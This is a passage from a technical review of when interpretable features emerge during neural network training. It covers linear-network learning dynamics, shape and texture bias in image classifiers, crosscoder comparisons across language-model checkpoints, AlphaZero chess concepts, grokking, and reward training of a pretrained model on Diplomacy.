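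To estimate how common such features are, researchers would have to choose the agents and tests in advance and report every result. To separate the explanations, they could train one copy of the Sokoban network on 100 levels and another on 900,000, then count the path channels in each. Taufeeque and colleagues have developed an automatic way to label these channels, so unlike the CoinRun experiment, the comparison would not depend on human ratings.

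## When in training features appear

Most of the evidence on features comes from networks that have finished training. To find out when a feature formed, researchers can save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training and run the same tests on each one. For one simple kind of network, they can calculate the timing exactly.

### An exact solution for linear networks

A deep linear network has several layers of weights but never replaces negative values with zero. With two layers, its output is $\hat y = W_2 W_1 x$. A single layer could compute the same function, but two layers learn it differently. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) calculated how such a network learns facts about living things, such as that a canary can fly.

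They split the correlations between items and properties into independent patterns, called modes. One mode separates animals from plants, and another separates birds from fish. A mode's strength $s$ is a singular value, and it is large if the distinction predicts many properties of many items. If the weights start small and the inputs are nearly uncorrelated, the size of a mode in the network at time $t$ is

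$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

Here $a_0$ is the starting size, and $\tau$ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. The mode reaches half its final size when $t = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln(s/a_0 - 1)$. The table compares two modes with $a_0 = 0.01$ and $\tau = 1$.

| | Mode of strength 4 | Mode of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches 10% of final size | 0.47 | 1.20 |
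| Reaches 50% | 0.75 | 2.30 |
| Reaches 90% | 1.02 | 3.40 |
| Reaches 50% in a network with one layer | 0.69 | 0.68 |

When the strong mode is half formed, the weak one has reached only 4% of its final size. The network therefore learns broad distinctions, such as animal versus plant, before finer ones, such as bird versus fish. In a single-layer network, both modes grow at about the same pace.

Growth in the deep network also looks sudden. The formula is the solution of

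$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{2}{\tau}\,a\,(s - a)$$

so a mode grows slowly while $a$ is small. This happens because the update to each layer is multiplied by the weights of the other, and both start near zero. A starting size of 0.0001 instead of 0.01 delays the strong mode's halfway point from 0.75 to 1.32, but the climb from 10% to 90% still takes 0.55. The longer wait makes the same climb look more abrupt. An earlier paper, *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), had already described these long plateaus and rapid transitions. A feature that seems to appear suddenly may therefore have been growing all along, without any change in the data.

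The network can also make temporary mistakes. Once it has learned to separate animals from plants, but not yet birds from fish, its estimate of the chance that a salmon can fly rises. The estimate falls when the network learns to separate birds from fish. A checkpoint from this period would give a misleading picture of what the network eventually learns.

The solution leaves the hidden layer free to rotate, so it predicts when a distinction can be decoded from that layer but not whether any single unit will be interpretable. Linear networks also cannot compute many useful features. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) builds on this theory to study ReLU networks, which replace negative values with zero, including how they form units that respond to a mixture of things.

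### Textures before objects

Image classifiers also seem to learn broad distinctions first. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) examined which labels AlexNet confused during training. After one epoch (one pass through the photographs), the network already separated some large groups of classes, and subgroups emerged in the second epoch. *Let's Agree to Agree* (2019) reports that classifiers use only a few labels at first and add more specific ones later, and that different networks learn the classes in a similar order.

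Features in early layers tend to settle first. In AlexNet, the responses of early-layer units changed little after the first two epochs, while deeper layers took longer to settle. Since early layers mainly detect edges and colours, this suggests that edge and colour features settle before object features.

In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) trained a ResNet-18 to classify scenes and used an automatic method to label its units after 1, 11 and 40 epochs. After the first epoch, units in the last group of layers responded to lines, patterns and textures, and object and scene labels appeared there only later. Because this order occurred within the deeper layers, it is not just a result of early layers settling first. Two of the three units they followed individually kept the same concepts for the last 30 epochs.

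Khan and colleagues also trained the network with a learning rate that was too high. The network reached only 3% accuracy, and its units remained bunched around similar concepts. However, the automatic labels describe each unit's best match from a fixed list, so a partly formed object detector might be labeled as a texture detector.

*Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) used a method that does not need labels for units. It compared a unit's activations on pairs of images that shared either an object's shape or a texture. If a unit's activations correlate across pairs with the same shape but different textures, the unit carries information about shape. The paper used these correlations to estimate how many of a layer's dimensions represent shape and how many represent texture.

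Islam and colleagues applied this method to 18 checkpoints of a ResNet-50 over 90 epochs of ImageNet training. In the last group of layers, the estimated number of dimensions encoding shape rose during training, while the number encoding texture fell. The trained network still had about twice as many dimensions for texture as for shape (692 and 349 out of 2,048). In a network trained on images repainted in random styles, the number for shape rose faster and ended higher, at 536, so the training data affect both when a network learns shape and how many dimensions encode it. The researchers conclude that a classifier learns most of its information about shape in the first few epochs, although shape's share of the layer continues to grow after that.

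CLIP, the network trained to match images with captions, changes in the same direction. *On the dynamic evolution of CLIP texture-shape bias* (2025) found a strong preference for texture at the start of training that declined as training continued.

Two results complicate this order. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that units in a ResNet-50 quickly became selective for particular classes during the first epoch. In the middle layers, this selectivity fell sharply over the next three to five epochs, so a unit that seems to detect a class early in training may later stop doing so. *FastCAV* (2025) tracked textures in a ResNet-50 using a kind of linear probe, and the probes' accuracy jumped each time the training procedure divided the learning rate by ten. A sudden improvement in decodability can therefore come from the training schedule rather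 than from anything the network has just learned about the data.

### Easy features take over

When a feature appears depends on more than the strength of a pattern in the data. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested how much it matters that some features are easier to extract than others. They made images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and probed AlexNet and ResNet-50 before and after training.

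Even without training, the networks' upper layers carried information about colour, shape and texture. Colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. The researchers then trained networks on images in which two of these properties predicted the label equally well. The property that had been easier to decode before training became much easier to decode than the other, which sometimes became harder to decode than before training. This order differs from the reliance on texture in ImageNet classifiers, so which property is easy depends on the images.

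Networks trained to classify one property, such as shape, lost some information about unrelated properties. In the PPO agents that Anand and colleagues tested on Atari games, many variables were similarly harder to decode than in an untrained network. This effect can therefore come from training on classification as well as training by reward.

An easy feature can displace a more reliable one. Hermann and Lampinen trained a small network on lists of 32 ones and zeros containing two clues to the label, an easy one that a single layer could extract and a hard one that required several layers. The hard clue was right 90% of the time. When the easy clue was right only 80% of the time, the network still relied mainly on it, and the hard clue was difficult to decode.

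The linear theory suggests why a hard clue takes longer to learn. Suppose the label is 1 if an odd number of four random bits are 1. Flipping any bit changes the label, but knowing a single bit does not help predict it, because the other three are equally likely to have an odd or an even total. The correlation between each bit and the label is therefore zero, as is the strength $s$ of any mode linking them. A linear network would never learn this rule, but a nonlinear network can after it builds useful combinations of bits.

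Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a network to output both this kind of feature and an easy one, the value of a single bit. The network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later. By the end it output both perfectly on new examples, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer than the hard one. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature.

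Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. *Representation biases* (2025) also notes that learning order explains only part of the gap. Another reason may be that a network can compute a hard feature in many ways, which spreads the feature over several patterns of activation.

Searching for features by their size can therefore miss some that a network has learned. In Lampinen and colleagues' network, the two directions with the most variation separated the examples by the easy feature but barely separated them by the hard one. Effective rank ignores a layer's weakest directions, so it could also miss an agent's saw detector if the detector formed late and contributes little to the layer's overall variation, even if it is reliable.

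### Following features through a language model

Developers of some language models have published many checkpoints, which let researchers follow training in more detail. In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) studied a model with 1.8 billion weights trained mainly on English and Japanese. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer at each of six checkpoints, from step 10 to step 988,240. Each autoencoder had 32,768 entries, with 32 active at a time.

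For each entry, they collected up to 50 of the texts that activated it most. They labeled the entry English or Japanese if at least 90% of that text was in that language, and mixed otherwise. They also sorted 100 entries per checkpoint by hand, by whether each responded to a single token, to different words with the same or related meanings, or to nothing identifiable.

Early on, most entries mixed the two languages because they responded to apparently random fragments. Entries for a single language then became more common, many responding to one token, such as the English word "known". Later, mixed entries increased again, but these connected the two languages, such as one that responded to passages defining a term in either language. The share of entries with no identifiable meaning fell throughout.

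Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on random networks can produce entries that are easy to describe. This does not necessarily conflict with the random fragments Inaba and colleagues found at the start of training, because the two studies used different models, and Heap and colleagues used automatic scores while Inaba and colleagues judged meanings by hand. Inaba and colleagues acknowledge that sorting by hand is subjective. Their method also cannot trace an individual feature through training, because entry 9 at one checkpoint has no connection to entry 9 at the next.

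A crosscoder solves this problem by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, ran the same text through each checkpoint $c$ to get activations $x_c$, then trained a network of the form

$$f = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_c W^c_e\, x_c\Big), \qquad \hat x_c = W^c_d f + b_c$$

The list of entries $f$ is the same for all checkpoints, but each checkpoint has its own direction for every entry. The crosscoder can therefore match a feature whose direction has rotated during training, as long as it responds to the same text. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are an entry's directions at two checkpoints, its relative strength at the second is

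$$\frac{\lVert d_2 \rVert}{\lVert d_1 \rVert + \lVert d_2 \rVert}$$

A value near 0 means the entry belongs mostly to the earlier checkpoint, a value near 1 means it belongs mostly to the later one, and 0.5 means it is equally strong in both.

Bayazit and colleagues also measured whether each entry affects the model's output. For pairs of possible next words, one grammatical and one not, they estimated how much setting an entry to zero would reduce the model's preference for the grammatical one. Dividing the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total over all checkpoints shows when the entry matters most.

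In a Pythia model with a billion weights, accuracy on verb agreement rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. The features that mattered at 1 billion tokens included detectors for word endings such as "-ists". By 4 billion tokens, the model had a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students", and by 286 billion it had one for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions". In another model, OLMo, the activations kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off, so steady accuracy does not show that the features have stopped changing.

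### False emergence in a crosscoder

A crosscoder can make an old feature look new. Its training loss includes a penalty for each active entry in proportion to the length of its direction at every checkpoint, which can push a weak direction to zero. Suppose that an entry has an activation of 1 and that a checkpoint represents the feature with true strength $m$. If the penalty has a weight of 0.4, the crosscoder chooses the length $d$ that minimises

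$$(m - d)^2 + 0.4\,d$$

The best length is $d = m - 0.2$, or zero if the true strength $m$ is below 0.2. If $m$ is 0.15 at one checkpoint and 0.30 at the next, the crosscoder gives lengths of 0 and 0.10. The feature has only doubled in strength, but its relative strength at the later checkpoint is 1, as if it had not existed at the earlier one.

Splitting can cause a similar error. If a unit responds to "man" at one checkpoint and to both "man" and "woman" at the next, the crosscoder may use two entries for it, so that one feature seems to vanish and another to appear. One published entry for Pythia detects "man" inside words. Of its total effect, 52% came at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. The model may have stopped relying on this feature and later started again, or a different entry may have carried the same information at 4 billion tokens.

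Very early checkpoints are also difficult to study because sparse methods often reconstruct their activations poorly, and any feature lost this way will seem to form late. Bayazit and colleagues report that their crosscoders reconstructed these checkpoints well, usually with little increase in the model's prediction error. They also compared the results from groups of three checkpoints with those from pairs. Training a separate linear probe at each checkpoint would be a useful additional check. If the same probe were used throughout, a feature whose direction rotated would seem to appear or disappear.

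### Chess concepts and game screens

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learns chess by playing against itself, without human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used probes to test for human chess concepts at every layer of its network and at successive stages of training. The probes could reliably reconstruct many of the concepts from the network's activations, so self-play can produce features that correspond to human ideas. However, the reconstruction was usually incomplete. This may be because the network lacks part of a concept, represents it in a form the probe cannot read, or represents a version that differs from the human definition.

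The same study tracked how the value function relates to these concepts over time. If $c_i$ is the human score for concept $i$ in a position, one can approximate the network's value as

$$V \approx w_0 + \sum_i w_i c_i$$

and fit the weights $w_i$ again at each stage. A concept might become decodable before its weight grows, which would suggest that the network represented it before relying on it. The weights only describe correlations, though, so confirming this would require changing the activations.

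AlphaZero receives the positions of the pieces, not an image, so its early layers do not have to learn to detect them. There seems to be much less evidence on when features form in agents that play from pixels. Pandey (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained five agents on CoinRun and made saliency maps at five points across a million training steps. One agent received extra reward for situations it predicted badly, and its maps gradually concentrated on platform edges and objects to collect. A DQN agent's maps remained diffuse, and its reward stayed low.

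Pandey's saliency maps are weak evidence about features, because saliency maps do not show what an agent represents. Pandey also trained an autoencoder on each agent's screens and treated clear reconstructions as a sign of good internal representations. But the autoencoder never received the agents' activations, so its results depend on which screens the agents reached. All five agents trained on only ten levels, and for a tiny fraction of the two billion steps Hilton and colleagues used.

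The linear theory does not apply directly to reinforcement-learning agents, because it assumes that the strength of each pattern in the training data stays fixed. An agent that rarely gets past the first obstacle receives little training on anything beyond it. As it improves, new patterns enter its data and others become rare. Even an easily learned feature might therefore form late, because the agent had not yet reached the situations that require it.

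To separate these causes, a researcher could save checkpoints of a CoinRun agent during training and record one fixed set of screens from varied levels. Probes trained on each checkpoint's activations for those screens would show when saws, enemies and coins become decodable, and the training logs would show when the agent started encountering them regularly. Removing each feature at each checkpoint would show when the agent began to use it.

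### Features that form after the training data are fitted

Sometimes a network fits its training examples long before it works on new ones. Inaba and colleagues describe this delayed generalization, known as grokking, as a sudden improvement on new examples after the network has overfitted.

The usual illustration is clock arithmetic. With a clock of 97 hours, 50 + 60 equals 13, and there are 9,409 pairs of numbers to add. A network trained on some of these pairs could memorise each answer. It could also represent every number as an angle around the clock, so that adding numbers means adding angles. If the two angles are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the network can calculate the position of the answer from

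$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

Both methods fit the training pairs, but only the angles give the right answer for new pairs.

One explanation for the delay is that the network can memorise the examples sooner than it can learn to use the angles, but memorising needs larger weights. Suppose training includes a penalty of 0.001 times the sum of the squared weights, and this sum is 100 for the memorised solution and 20 for the one that uses angles. The penalties are then 0.1 and 0.02. Early in training, the errors on the examples are much larger than this difference, so they largely determine how the weights change. Once the network has memorised the examples, the errors are close to zero, and the penalty can slowly move the weights towards the solution that uses angles.

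The test score could rise suddenly even if the features form gradually. The features might grow alongside the memorised answers and start to determine the output only when they are strong enough. Inaba and colleagues regard the relationship between such jumps and a network's internal state as an open problem.

The diversity hypothesis could be tested by looking for grokking in agents trained on few levels. Hilton and colleagues' agents trained on only 100 CoinRun levels had few interpretable features. If much longer training on the same levels, with a penalty on large weights, eventually produced general features, varied levels would not be strictly necessary. No published experiment appears to have tested this. An agent might also never learn the general solution, because 100 levels may not contain enough information to favour it.

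### Reward training after pretraining

For many agents, reinforcement learning now starts from a language model already trained to predict text, rather than from random weights. When such a model becomes good at a game, it may have formed new features or learned to use existing ones differently.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied a pretrained model with 235 billion weights as it learned Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and compete for territory. The model was rewarded mainly for gaining territory. The researchers ran its game transcripts through a different language model that already had a sparse autoencoder with about 262,000 entries. They then looked for entries whose activity changed over the 25 rounds of training and grouped related ones.

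The groups corresponded to changes in the model's behaviour, such as how often it corrected itself mid-thought, spoke as Napoleon or switched languages. Of 29 groups, 26 significantly helped other language models tell early passages from late ones, compared with 9 of 20 individual entries. These results show that the model's behaviour changed in ways a person can name, but not whether its features changed, because the autoencoder analysed another model's activations on the transcripts. The autoencoder's dictionary was also fixed before the training began, so it could not gain an entry for a new feature.

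The training method limited the changes inside the Diplomacy model but does not settle the question either. Yan and colleagues left the original weights alone and trained small additions to them, called low-rank adapters. If $W$ is one of the original weight matrices, the adapted version is

$$W' = W + BA$$

where the product $BA$ can change the output in at most 32 directions. Those directions could strengthen existing features, or they could carry new combinations of them.

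Research on other kinds of further training suggests a mixture of the two. When Zhou and colleagues continued training an ImageNet classifier on scenes, some units kept their concepts and others took on new ones. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which each feature has a direction that a later part of the network reads. If a new task never activates an old feature, ordinary gradient descent leaves its direction unchanged, although a penalty on large weights can make it fade. The largest changes occur when a feature is active in both tasks but the new task requires the opposite response. A feature can also survive intact while the later part of the network can no longer read it, so a drop in performance does not prove that the feature has gone.

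A crosscoder trained on the model before and after reward training could help distinguish these cases. Bayazit and colleagues note that other researchers have used crosscoders to compare pretrained models with versions trained further. If an entry's relative strength is about 0.5 but 90% of its effect on the chosen action comes after reward training, the model has probably learned to use a feature it already had. If its relative strength is close to 1, the feature may be new. The researcher would need to rule out the matching errors described above, for example by testing whether a probe could already decode the variable from the pretrained model.
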